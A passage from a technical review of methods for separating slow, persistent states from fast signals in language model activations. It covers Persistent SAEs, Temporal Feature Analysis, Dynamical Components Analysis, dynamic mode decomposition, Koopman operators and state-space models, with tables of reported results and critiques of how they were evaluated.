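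Averaging the features of an existing SAE might make a new kind of SAE unnecessary. Luo and colleagues tested this in Gemma. They kept the encoder of the trained BatchTopK SAE, passed its activations through the same update, and refitted the decoder. Some versions used one fixed $\lambda$ for all features, and another learned a $\lambda_j$ for each. They then trained probes to predict the subject of each token in exam questions that had been joined together. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, for probes that read a given share of the dictionary. Features that share a fixed $\lambda$ can't be ranked by speed, so they were added to the probes in random order.

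| Features | Variance explained | AUC, 0.5% of features | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no averaging | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, fixed λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK, fixed λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, fixed λ = 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BatchTopK, learned λ, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent, random order | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
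| Persistent, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Averaging with a fixed $\lambda$ ruins the reconstruction because it blurs the token-specific features. Learning the coefficients afterwards preserves the reconstruction, but the slowest features contain little information about the subject. Luo and colleagues conclude that features trained on single tokens are unsuitable for carrying forward, and that the encoder and the decay rates have to be learned together. The 0.79 from only 82 features supports this conclusion.

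However, plain averaging might be the better choice for someone who only wants to identify the subject. With all the features available, averaging at $\lambda = 0.9$ reaches 0.91, well above the Persistent SAE's 0.83. Joint training has the advantage of gathering the information into a small set of features that can be found without labels, while the SAE still reconstructs the activations.

### Why slow features score lower on interpretability

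To score the interpretability of the SAEs being compared, a language model, GPT-4o mini, read the passages where a feature was most active, wrote a short explanation of the feature, and used that explanation to predict where the feature would be active in new text. The fast features of the Persistent SAE matched or beat the best baseline, scoring 0.93 in Pythia and 0.89 in Gemma, but its slow features scored 0.84 and 0.79.

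Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the test and the features. The test scores the activation $a_{j,t}$ at single tokens, but a slow feature tends to fire on punctuation and conjunctions, where language models are known to gather context. An explanation such as "cosmology" may describe the passage correctly without predicting which comma the feature fires on. Fast features fire more on nouns, and often on a fixed string such as "U.S. Pat. No.", which is easy to describe and predict. Luo and colleagues also cite work showing that different features can receive nearly the same description, so they study the slow features as a group.

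This explanation is plausible, but the scores would look the same if many slow features had no single meaning and mainly averaged several weak signals. The clear examples of slow features, such as cosmology, ethnic conflict and cancer research, do not show which possibility is true, because Luo and colleagues chose them from features that scored above 0.85. Scoring each feature's explanation against the state $h_{j,t}$ over whole passages would distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues score whole contexts of 128 tokens in this way, though not for Persistent SAEs.

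## Can the slow part be defined as what the past predicts?

Temporal SAEs reward features for changing little between neighbouring tokens, and Persistent SAEs carry feature values forward at learned rates. Temporal Feature Analysis, from Lubana and colleagues, instead splits the activation at each position into a part that can be inferred from earlier activations and a remainder that holds new information. The predictable part should include slow signals, since a signal that stays the same for many tokens is easy to predict. That part can also include signals that change quickly in predictable ways.

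### The independence assumption in SAE training

Lubana and colleagues start from what the usual SAE objective takes for granted. Leaving out the constant vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, an SAE minimises, over a sequence of $T$ tokens,

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_t - W_{\mathrm{dec}}f_t\|^2 + \beta\,R(f_t)\Big),$$

where $R$ is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the feature activations, and $\beta$ is its weight. Minimising $L$ is the same as maximising $e^{-L}$, which factors into

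$$e^{-L} = \prod_{t} e^{-\|x_t - W_{\mathrm{dec}}f_t\|^2}\;\times\;\prod_{t} e^{-\beta R(f_t)}.$$

In Bayesian terms, the product on the left is the likelihood, which measures how well the features account for the activations. The product on the right is the prior, the probability of a set of feature activations before seeing any data. It has one factor per token, and every factor is the same function, so the prior treats the feature activations at each token as an independent draw from a single distribution. Any penalty that adds up over tokens leads to the same result. This includes BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features, once a Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a penalty per token.

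If one feature stays on for ten tokens with an activation of 10, the penalty is $100\beta$. The penalty is the same if ten different features each come on for one token with an activation of 10. Under a prior that gives higher probability to lasting states, the penalty would be smaller for the feature that stayed on.

An SAE's features can still persist under this assumption, because they depend on activations that are correlated over time. Luo and colleagues measured such persistence in ordinary SAEs. The assumption matters when several sets of features reconstruct the activations about equally well, and a dictionary much larger than the layer allows many such sets.

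The single distribution also implies that a token late in a text needs no more features, on average, than an early one. But Lubana and colleagues find that activations spread over more dimensions as a text goes on. They also prove that if the activations near some point vary in $m$ independent directions and only $K < m$ features may be active, no fixed set of $K$ features can reconstruct the whole neighbourhood. This is because $K$ writing directions span at most $K$ dimensions. An SAE with a low error must therefore switch features between nearby activations, so a state that changes smoothly can look like a series of unrelated features turning on and off.

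### How Temporal Feature Analysis divides an activation

The method uses one dictionary $W$, whose columns serve as both reading and writing directions, and processes each position in four steps:

1. It encodes the current and all earlier activations as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero.
2. A layer of attention compares the current encoding with the earlier ones and combines the earlier ones into a predicted code, $z^{\mathrm{pred}}_t$, giving more weight to those that match better.
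3. It scales the vector $u_t = W z^{\mathrm{pred}}_t$ to fit $x_t$ as closely as possible and subtracts it.
4. It encodes what is left with an ordinary SAE step that keeps only a few features. This gives the novel code, $z^{\mathrm{new}}_t$.

Step 3 makes the predicted part $\alpha_t u_t$ and the remainder $x_t - \alpha_t u_t$ orthogonal by using the best scaling factor, $\alpha_t = x_t^\top u_t / u_t^\top u_t$. For example, if $x_t = (3,4)$ and $u_t = (2,0)$, the factor is 1.5, the predicted part is $(3,0)$ and the remainder is $(0,4)$.

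With the scaling folded into the predicted code, the training loss is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\big\|x_t - W\big(z^{\mathrm{pred}}_t + z^{\mathrm{new}}_t\big)\big\|^2 + \beta\,R\big(z^{\mathrm{new}}_t\big)\Big).$$

The penalty applies only to the novel code, so the method assumes independence only for the new information. The predicted code may be correlated over time and use any number of features. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the new information need not be independent either.

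This loss doesn't determine which part should explain what, so the two compete. In successful runs, the novel code explains most of the activation at first, and the predicted code takes over as the dictionary improves. In some runs, rarely with Gemma but often with Llama, the novel code suddenly took over again and left nothing for the predicted code to explain. Switching the novel code from TopK, which allows every token the same number of features, to BatchTopK solved the problem. At layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, however, the predicted code never came to dominate. Lubana and colleagues suggest training each part on its own target, as in a Kalman filter, a classical method that forecasts a hidden state and then corrects the forecast with each new measurement. Until someone does so, the "predictable" part is whatever the attention layer learned to explain in training.

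### Do the predicted codes follow the slow part?

Lubana and colleagues trained the method and three standard SAEs on a billion activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, and on stories and code the two were within a percentage point of each other. A version with only the predicted code explained 40% on web text.

To test whether the predicted code is slow, they split each activation trajectory, from stories of up to 100 tokens, into a slow part and a fast part. The slow part contained frequencies up to a tenth of the highest possible one, or periods of at least 20 tokens, and held about half of the signal. They then compared each code with the two parts using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two representations give the same pattern of similarities between tokens and 0 when the patterns are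 unrelated.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predicted code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In stories, then, the predictable part and the slow part largely coincide, partly because of the design. The predicted code combines earlier tokens, which are almost the same for neighbouring positions. As with the states of Persistent SAEs, this kind of averaging produces smoothness even from pure noise.

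The test on event boundaries has a similar weakness. GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories in which the situation changes suddenly, and labelled the events. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the mean code and computed the cosine similarity between tokens. For the predicted code, tokens from the same event were much more similar than tokens from different events. For the novel code and the SAEs, similarity was generally low even within an event. In other stories, clusters of predicted codes followed the order of the story, while clusters of SAE codes grouped tokens by word, such as every "and". A comparison with a running average of the raw activations would have been a harder test, because a running average also looks similar throughout an event.

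Garden-path sentences at first lead the reader to a wrong analysis. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is the verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 of these and 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and compared the averages. They reasoned that a model reading from left to right has to keep both analyses open until the object arrives, so the verb should be about as similar to the subject in the ambiguous sentences as in the controls. The predicted code gave nearly the same similarities for both kinds of sentence, while the SAE codes and the novel code varied widely. But a code that blurs neighbouring words would also give the same similarities for both. Clustering individual sentences gives more specific evidence, since the predicted codes grouped "man" according to the correct analysis and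 the SAE codes grouped it according to the misleading one.

For the in-context test, Lubana and colleagues placed nine random words on a 3 × 3 grid, took a random walk of 500 steps between neighbouring words, and gave Gemma the list of words visited. The model can learn the grid only from this list. The two-dimensional PCA projection of the predicted code reproduced the grid, while the SAE codes and the novel code reproduced it only partly. They also replaced the last token's position in the projection with that of another word and checked whether the model's next-word predictions moved to that word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words with the predicted code and for none with the SAEs. Two of the four also responded to an intervention on the novel code.

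The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations, with activations from the chat version of Gemma, although all the methods were trained on the base model. A two-dimensional map of the predicted codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and a single conversation followed a smooth path through it. The path's tortuosity, a measure of how much it winds, was about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the SAE codes and the novel code. The map also showed a steady gradient from early to late tokens. Most of the conversations had a single turn in this window, with the user's tokens first and the assistant's after, so the effects of speaker and position are hard to separate.

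### The cost of a learned predictor

Luo and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis with the same dictionary size, sparsity budget and number of tokens as their other SAEs, but the whole model is 15 to 43 times as large as a standard SAE. This is because its attention layer works on codes of 16,384 entries, so its four square weight matrices contain 1.07 billion parameters in total.

| Model | Method | Variance explained | Interpretability | Parameters (millions) |
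|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.94 | 0.91 | 25.2 |
| | Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1,086.4 |
| | Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.93 | 25.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.87 | 75.5 |
| | Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1,111.6 |
| | Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.89 | 75.5 |

The interpretability scores are for the novel code in Temporal Feature Analysis and for the fast features in the Persistent SAE, which scored higher than its other groups. The full predicted code had about 2,660 non-zero entries per token in Pythia and 3,680 in Gemma. With only the 20 entries that contributed most, the decoder explained 24% of the variance in Pythia and 29% in Gemma. The predicted code is therefore not a short list of features that a person could name one by one.

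Unlike Luo and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues found that reconstruction was no worse than with standard SAEs. Lubana and colleagues trained on twice as many tokens, and Luo and colleagues used TopK for the novel code, the setting that had made training unstable on Llama. The replication is a fair guide to how the method performs on an ordinary budget, but it may understate what careful training can achieve. The billion parameters may also be unnecessary, since reconstruction was about as good when Lubana and colleagues made the attention layer's internal dimensions smaller. They also found that the predicted codes have an effective rank of only 20 to 30, although the codes use about 2,000 dictionary features.

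### Maximising predictability with a linear method

A linear method can pursue the same goal without attention or a dictionary. Clark, Livezey and Bouchard (2019) introduced Dynamical Components Analysis (DCA) in *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis*. Like SFA, it looks for weighted sums of the coordinates, but it chooses those whose past says most about their future. Let $H(T)$ be the entropy, or uncertainty, of a window of $T$ successive outputs. The mutual information between $T$ past and $T$ future steps is

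$$I_T = H(\text{past}) + H(\text{future}) - H(\text{past and future}) = 2H(T) - H(2T).$$

The second form requires stationarity, so that every window of the same length has the same entropy. Clark and colleagues call $I_T$ the predictive information, a term they take from earlier work in physics. It is zero for white noise, whose entropy grows in exact proportion to the length of the window. If the outputs are also Gaussian,

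$$I_T = \log|\Sigma_T| - \tfrac12\log|\Sigma_{2T}|,$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance matrix of $T$ successive outputs, assembled from the lagged covariances, and $|\cdot|$ is the determinant.

For a single output and $T=1$, this reduces to $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho(1)^2)$. In the two-signal layer, it equals 1.16 for the slow signal and 0.02 for the fast one, so DCA returns the same weights as SFA, $(1,-3)$. The two methods differ in three situations.

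- **Negative autocorrelation.** The formula squares $\rho(1)$, so DCA, like VAMP, gives an alternating signal as high a score as a persistent one, whereas SFA puts the two at opposite ends of its ranking.
- **Several outputs that predict one another.** The repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0 looks like noise to SFA, and so does a second signal that repeats 0, 1, 0, −1. But the second signal's current value, with its sign reversed, is the first signal's next value. SFA ignores such correlations between outputs, and DCA counts them.
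- **Longer windows.** With $T=2$, DCA detects even one of these signals on its own, because each value is the negative of the one two steps earlier.

Clark and colleagues found the third difference in recordings from 109 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex. The output chosen with $T=1$, which is also SFA's choice, had the higher one-step autocorrelation, while the output chosen with $T=20$ had stronger oscillations at longer lags. DCA's outputs also predicted better than SFA's in all four datasets, which covered motor cortex, rat hippocampus, city temperatures and a motion sensor. The advantage often grew with $T$. These gains are in forecasting and decoding, and an oscillation may not be useful to someone who wants a lasting state.

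DCA also ranks equally slow signals differently. Clark and colleagues compare two Gaussian signals with a timescale of $k$ steps, one with autocorrelation $e^{-\tau/k}$ and the other with $e^{-\tau^2/k^2}$. For large $k$ and long windows, predictive information is about $\tfrac12\log(k/2)$ for the first and $0.15\,k^4$ for the second. With $k=20$, these are about 1.2 and 24,000. A topic that holds steady and then jumps at random moments also has the first kind of autocorrelation, and a smooth drift has the second. In real activations, noise would greatly reduce the second number, but DCA could still rank a drift that follows the position in the text above the topic.

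The extra information makes DCA harder to compute, because the method has no eigenvalue solution. Clark and colleagues instead search for the subspace with gradient methods, typically from five random starting points. The search does not rank the directions within the subspace. Two related methods have the same aim. Predictable Feature Analysis fits an explicit prediction model along with the weights, and the past-future information bottleneck compresses the past into a summary that retains as much information as possible about the future.

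### Predictable but fast, slow but unpredictable

The walk on the 3 × 3 grid contains a perfectly predictable fast signal. If the nine words are coloured like a chessboard, every step goes from black to white or back, so a signal that is +1 on black and −1 on white flips at every token. One past value is enough to predict it, yet its mean squared step is 4, the maximum. The grid stays the same for the whole walk, so it is a slow state in the ordinary sense. The predicted codes reflected the grid by giving each word its own place, so they also varied with the current word. If the walk picks every neighbour with equal probability, the row of the current word has an autocorrelation of 0.57 at lag 1 and 0.33 at lag 2, which is a timescale of two tokens.

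A change of topic is the opposite case. Suppose a text has 200 tokens of botany followed by 200 tokens of law, and let the topic signal be −1 and then +1. It changes once in 399 steps, so its mean squared step is 0.01. Now predict each value as the average of the previous ten. The prediction is exact until token 201, where it is −1 but the true value is +1, leaving a remainder of 2, which is larger than the signal. At token 206 the prediction is 0 and the remainder is 1, and the prediction is exact again from token 211. For ten tokens, the topic is split between the prediction and the remainder, and an analyst who treated the prediction as the state would at first classify the legal text as botany.

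Attention can shorten this transition by giving more weight to the few legal tokens available, but at token 201 there are none. The novel code should therefore be most informative about a slow state when that state changes. Lubana and colleagues found that, in the stories, the novel code mainly emphasised sudden changes in the narrative. Finding out when a state began would require both codes.

### What a learned predictor can absorb

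In Temporal Feature Analysis, the attention layer uses the current activation to choose which earlier tokens to draw on, and step 3 scales the result to fit the current activation, so the predicted part is not a forecast. Suppose the word "leaf" appears twice in a botany chapter, with the activation $t + 3w$ (topic plus word) both times. At the second occurrence, attention can find the first and copy it, so the predicted part is the whole activation and the remainder is zero. The word's identity, which lasts for one token, then counts as predictable, although nobody could have known from the preceding text alone that the next word would be "leaf". The clustering by event suggests that the trained layer does not mainly do this in stories, but it has more opportunity to in repetitive texts such as legal forms or computer code. Computing the query from the previous activation and leaving out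 the rescaling would make the predicted part a real forecast.

Even a real forecast would include things that few readers would call a state. After "U.S. Pat.", the token "No" is almost certain, and so is a closing bracket at many points in a program. Position in the text is also predictable, and the gradient from early to late tokens in the dialogue map suggests that the predicted code contains position.

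On stories, web text and code, the predicted part supplied 74 to 81% of the length of the reconstruction but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign of a slowly moving context, which affects the average error more than the token-by-token variation. A vector that is the same in every text would have the same effect, since it is perfectly predictable and adds length but no variance. Subtracting the corpus's mean activation before training would show how much of the predicted part is context and how much is this constant offset.

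## Can a fitted dynamical system separate slow from fast?

Temporal Feature Analysis predicts each activation with an attention layer over all past activations. A fitted dynamical system uses a much simpler predictor, a single rule that maps the current activation to the next. The rule has modes, each with its own decay rate, and the slowly decaying modes are candidates for the slow state.

### One matrix for every step

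Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which gave the writing directions of the two-signal layer, takes the rule to be a matrix $K$ that predicts $x_{t+1}$ from $x_t$. For centred activations the least-squares answer is

$$K = C_1^\top C_0^{-1}.$$

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) comes from the study of fluids. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a jet in a crossflow, where DMD extracts the oscillation frequencies and spatial patterns directly from snapshots of the flow.

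Suppose the two-signal layer starts at $(4, 1)$, where both signals equal 1, and runs with no new input. The next two activations are $(1.55,\ 0.2)$ and $(1.0225,\ 0.04)$. The only matrix that takes the first activation to the second and the second to the third is the DMD matrix given earlier for this layer, with eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.2. After ten steps the activation is $(0.599,\ 0.000)$, so only the slow mode is left.

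Three snapshots were enough because the layer has two coordinates and no randomness. In a real layer, if a text has fewer tokens than the layer has coordinates, some matrix usually maps every activation exactly onto the next, even when the tokens are shuffled. The fit therefore has to be tested on other texts. A common precaution is to fit a smaller matrix. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, keep only the 100 leading directions of the data, compute the eigenvalues there and map the modes back to the full space. Like running PCA first, this can discard a slow signal with low variance.

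An eigenvalue of $K$ can be complex, in which case its magnitude gives the decay per step and its angle gives the speed of rotation. Slow modes have eigenvalues near the number 1, so a magnitude near 1 is not enough. The sine and cosine pair that a symmetrised TICA missed at lag 25 has eigenvalues $\pm i$ at that lag, so DMD recovers it as a pair that never decays.

A fitted dynamical system can recover a slow mode even when it predicts the next activation poorly. In the two-signal layer with its random inputs restored, the correct $K$ explains only 12% of the variance of the next activation, because the fast signal supplies most of the variance and is hard to predict. The same $K$ still recovers the slow mode exactly.

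### The Koopman operator

The Koopman operator extends the idea to systems that no matrix describes. It acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself. For a function $g$, Klus and colleagues define

$$(\mathcal{K}_\tau g)(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x_{t+\tau}) \mid x_t = x\big],$$

the expected value of $g$ after $\tau$ steps, given that the system is now at $x$. The operator is linear however the state moves, since the forecast of a sum is the sum of the forecasts. The price is that it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

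An eigenfunction is a function whose expected value shrinks by a constant factor at each time step. In the earlier example of a point on a drifting parabola, the height $x_2 - x_1^2$ is an eigenfunction if it decays geometrically. DMD cannot find it because it uses only weighted sums of the coordinates. Extended DMD adds chosen functions such as $x_1^2$, as nonlinear SFA does. Klus and colleagues call the best choice of functions an open problem, because too few give inaccurate results and too many lead to overfitting.

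A Koopman analysis can also produce more slow modes than there are slow states. Klus and colleagues work through the example of a single Gaussian variable that drifts back towards its mean. The variable has eigenvalue $\lambda$, a quadratic function of it has $\lambda^2$, a cubic has $\lambda^3$, and so on. For the slow signal $s$ of the two-signal layer, that gives 0.95 for $s$ and 0.90 for $s^2-1$, so an analyst who counted both would report two slow states instead of one.

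### State-space models and noise

DMD treats the measured activation as the complete state. A linear-Gaussian state-space model separates the state from the measurement:

$$s_{t+1} = \Lambda s_t + q_t, \qquad x_t = A s_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the random change in the state, $\varepsilon_t$ is measurement noise, and both are Gaussian. The equation for $x_t$ is the additive picture behind most of the methods so far, and the equation for $s_{t+1}$ adds a rule for movement.

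Noise can make a slow signal look fast under DMD. Suppose a single coordinate is the sum of a slow signal, with variance 1 and $\lambda = 0.95$, and independent noise of variance 4. The coordinate's lag-one autocorrelation is $0.95/5 = 0.19$, so DMD fits a fast mode. At lag 2 the autocorrelation is 0.18, far above the $0.19^2 = 0.036$ that a fast mode would give. A state-space model uses this pattern to recover $\lambda = 0.95$ and treats the remaining variance as noise.

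With the parameters known, the Kalman filter estimates the state from all measurements so far. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) notes that under these assumptions the filter has the smallest possible mean squared error. At each step it shrinks the old estimate by $\lambda$ and then moves it towards the new measurement by a fraction $G$, called the gain. In the example the gain settles at 0.11, and the update becomes

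$$\hat s_t = 0.845\,\hat s_{t-1} + 0.110\,x_t.$$

The error variance is 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the best estimate from the current measurement alone.

This update has almost the same form as the state of a feature in a Persistent SAE, and it may explain why the learned decay rates there were so small. The filter's carry-over of 0.845 is $(1-G)\lambda$, which depends on the noise as well as the signal. Without noise, the gain $G$ is 1 and the carry-over is 0, no matter how slowly the signal changes. If a transformer writes the topic clearly at every position, an optimal filter can read it from the current activation and doesn't need to carry it over from earlier ones.

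### Slow feature analysis as a limiting case

Turner and Sahani (2007) showed in *A Maximum-Likelihood Interpretation for Slow Feature Analysis* that SFA is a state-space model of this kind with the noise taken to zero. Their model has as many hidden signals as coordinates. The signals are independent and have unit variance, and each follows $s_{n,t+1} = \lambda_n s_{n,t} + q_{n,t}$ with its own $\lambda_n$ between 0 and 1. Without measurement noise, $s_t = Wx_t$ for an invertible matrix $W$ whose rows $w_n^\top$ are the reading directions. Apart from constants, the log-likelihood per position is

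$$\log|\det W| \;-\; \frac12\sum_n \frac{(1-\lambda_n)^2\, w_n^\top C_0 w_n + \lambda_n\, w_n^\top D\, w_n}{1-\lambda_n^2},$$

where $D$ is the covariance of the steps from SFA. The formula depends on the data only through $C_0$ and $D$, the two matrices that SFA uses. Setting the gradient to zero gives, for any two outputs $m$ and $n$, two equations in $w_m^\top C_0 w_n$ and $w_m^\top D w_n$. If $\lambda_m \neq \lambda_n$, both quantities must be zero. The best $W$ therefore makes $C_0$ and $D$ diagonal together, which is what the SFA eigenvectors do.

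The set of directions does not depend on the exact values of $\lambda_n$, as long as they differ, so SFA can find the right weights without knowing any timescale. SFA behaves like a model with no measurement noise, no more signals than coordinates, independent signals, constant decay rates, and a memory of one step. The model also assumes Gaussian signals, but SFA still finds a non-Gaussian one, such as a topic that jumps between two values, if the covariances have the right form.

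The assumption of no noise is the one most likely to fail in activations. A state-space model can include noise, but the analyst then has to estimate the noise, the mixing matrix and the dynamics together, usually with an iterative procedure that can converge to a poor solution.

### Recurrent networks and line attractors

In a recurrent network the rule is known, since the weights define $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t)$ for the state $h$ and input $u$. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the network maps to itself under some constant input $u^*$, often zero or the average input. Researchers find fixed points numerically, by starting from states the network has visited and minimising the distance between $h$ and $F(h, u^*)$. Near a fixed point,

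$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1}-h^*) + B\,(u_t - u^*),$$

where $J$ and $B$ are the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state and the input. The eigenvalues of $J$ give the decay rates. A token that moves the state by 1 along a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ still contributes $\lambda^{99}$ after 99 further tokens. That is 0.00003 for $\lambda = 0.9$, 0.37 for 0.99 and 0.91 for 0.999. If the fixed points form a line, the eigenvalue along it is 1 and the others are smaller. The network can then stop anywhere on the line and stay there, which allows it to store a running total. Such a line is a line attractor.

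In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found this arrangement in recurrent networks trained to label reviews as positive or negative. The fixed points lay close to a line, and the linearised dynamics had a slow mode along it while other directions decayed. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect, so the position on the line tracked the review's accumulated sentiment. The same mechanism appeared across network types and datasets.

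This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the network's own update rule. DMD fitted to the same states might have given a different answer. For a unit that only copies a property of the current token, DMD returns that property's autocorrelation in the texts as an eigenvalue, even though the derivative of the update with respect to the old state is 0. Including the input in the regression fixes the error in this case. The task was also convenient because it has a single label at the end, which a running total of word scores largely predicts.

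Modern state-space language models also have a known update rule. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes them as carrying a latent state with linear dynamics driven by the input tokens. *Kalman Linear Attention* points out that Mamba, a widely used design, computes the parameters of the update from the current token. A mode can therefore be slow at one token and fast at the next, so no single set of eigenvalues describes the network.

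### Why transformers are harder

A transformer's next activation depends on more than $x_t$. Attention at position $t+1$ uses the earlier positions directly, so two texts with the same activation at $t$ can have different activations at $t+1$, even if the next token is the same. There is therefore no fixed map $F$ from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ to linearise or search for fixed points. The matrix that DMD returns describes the average relation between neighbouring activations in the sampled texts.

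A one-step model can miss a slow variable entirely. Suppose a layer writes the topic only at every other token, as $+1$ in botany texts and $-1$ in legal ones, and writes 0 in between. The autocorrelation is 0 at lag 1 and 1 at lag 2. DMD at lag 1 therefore gives an eigenvalue of 0, meaning no memory, although attention recovers the topic perfectly every two tokens. Comparing lags reveals the failure, because under a one-step rule the eigenvalue at lag 2 would be the square of the eigenvalue at lag 1, but here it is 1 instead of 0. Chen and colleagues note that in molecular simulation, the assumption of no memory beyond the current state becomes a better approximation as the lag grows.

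Another obstacle is that when a model reads text someone else wrote, the token at $t+1$ is new input that no rule can derive from the activations. Despite these obstacles, a single vector can contain a summary of the past. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), for instance, uses linear probes to read such summaries, called belief states, from the residual stream.

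### Fits along the text

Much of the Koopman work on language models follows a token through the layers. For each exam subject, Kayal and Dashti fit one matrix to all the layer transitions and report that it explains about 0.99 of the variance in the interior layers of Qwen2.5-3B. This result concerns depth and does not show what lasts along a text. It does show how much a score depends on its baseline. On five subjects, the average relative error was 0.190, compared with 0.245 for predicting that a layer changes nothing. Because the error is measured relative to the vector's length, a component that is the same everywhere also counts as explained. A nonlinear kernel version did much worse, with an error of 0.64 at best.

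Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, apply DMD along the text, to the MLP outputs of one layer in models fine-tuned to classify short texts. To find which words drive the classification, they rank each word by how strongly its change of state projects onto the five modes with the largest amplitudes, and compare the ranking with one from GPT-4.1. On detecting fake headlines with Llama 3.2 3B, the ranking recovered 76% of GPT-4.1's words, against 70% for PCA. On negative reviews the figures were 68% and 66%. PCA ignores word order, so these narrow margins suggest that dynamics contribute little. The DMD figures are also the best of four variants in each setting. The chosen modes need not be slow, because amplitude measures a mode's size, not how long it persists. Each text has at most 100 tokens, far fewer than the layer has coordinates, so a close fit within a text would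 be weak evidence for the fitted dynamics.

One matrix may not suit every text. In *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026) fit separate matrices to safe and unsafe text, then classify a new exchange by which set of matrices forecasts it better. They use token vectors from embedding models, regardless of which model wrote the text. On one safety dataset their best $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.0%, compared with 86.8% for a model fine-tuned on that dataset. The classifier would not work if the same matrix fitted both kinds of text equally well, but the matrices could differ because of vocabulary alone, since different words give different covariances.

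Switching models build in this dependence. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) describes them as linear within each regime, with a rule that changes when the regime does. The slow state is then partly discrete. If a regime continues with probability 0.95 at each step, it lasts 20 steps on average.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted such a model to the reasoning of eight language models. They took the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps, and reduced it to 40 principal components holding about half the variance. A single linear map explained about 51% of the variance of the next state. The errors fell into clusters, which they modelled as four regimes. Their ablations on held-out data gave these scores:

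| Model | $R^2$ for the next sentence |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all coordinates | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 |
| One linear map for everything | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each with a constant step | 0.35 |

Elsewhere, Carson and Reisizadeh report 0.68 for held-out trajectories. A dynamical model fitted to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems scored 0.73 on arithmetic, 0.65 on another task, and 0.48 on arithmetic with Mistral-7B, so the dynamics are at least partly specific to each language model.

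Several choices could inflate these scores. Carson and Reisizadeh dropped steps below a minimum size, which removes the cases in which little changes. They estimated the regimes with forward-backward inference, which normally uses later observations too. If it did so here, the forecast drew on the sentence it was meant to predict. They do not report how well simply carrying the current state forward would have done. The regimes were more clearly tied to a lasting condition in a test with planted misinformation. A three-regime model predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would end up accepting the false claim, compared with 55% for a linear model.

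*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) avoids the one-vector problem by taking all activations up to position $t$ as the state. A small transformer compresses them into 128 numbers, the macrostate $z_t$, and a second network predicts $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$. Training adjusts both networks so that the prediction matches the macrostate computed one token later. The aim is closure, meaning that once $z_t$ is known, the full activations add little to the prediction of $z_{t+1}$.

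On held-out text from GPT-OSS-20B solving mathematics problems, the predictor explained 91% of the variance of the next macrostate. The same type of predictor explained at most 72% when raw activations, principal components, SAE features or Temporal SAE features were each used to predict their own next value. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the variance explained was 91% to 98% for the macrostates and 57% to 79% for the best alternative.

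Each of these scores measures how well a representation predicts itself, which the macrostate was trained to do without having to reconstruct the activations. A running average of pure noise with a decay factor between 0.95 and 0.99 would also score 0.90 to 0.98, since the share explained is the square of the factor. The macrostates do contain more than smoothed noise, because their clusters follow phases of a solution such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking. However, single labels are short-lived, with mean runs of 2.9 to 4.7 tokens in the five groups of clusters for which Ustaomeroglu and Qu print figures.

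Temporal SAE features never beat the principal components in this test, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that training features to vary slowly does not make them predictable. But small steps do make a unit-variance signal predictable, with an unexplained share of at most $1-\rho(1)^2$. The Temporal SAE scored 0.61 on the mathematics problems, so the typical lag-one autocorrelation of its features is at most about 0.78, if the predictor does at least as well as a linear one. A simpler explanation of the result is that these features were not very slow.

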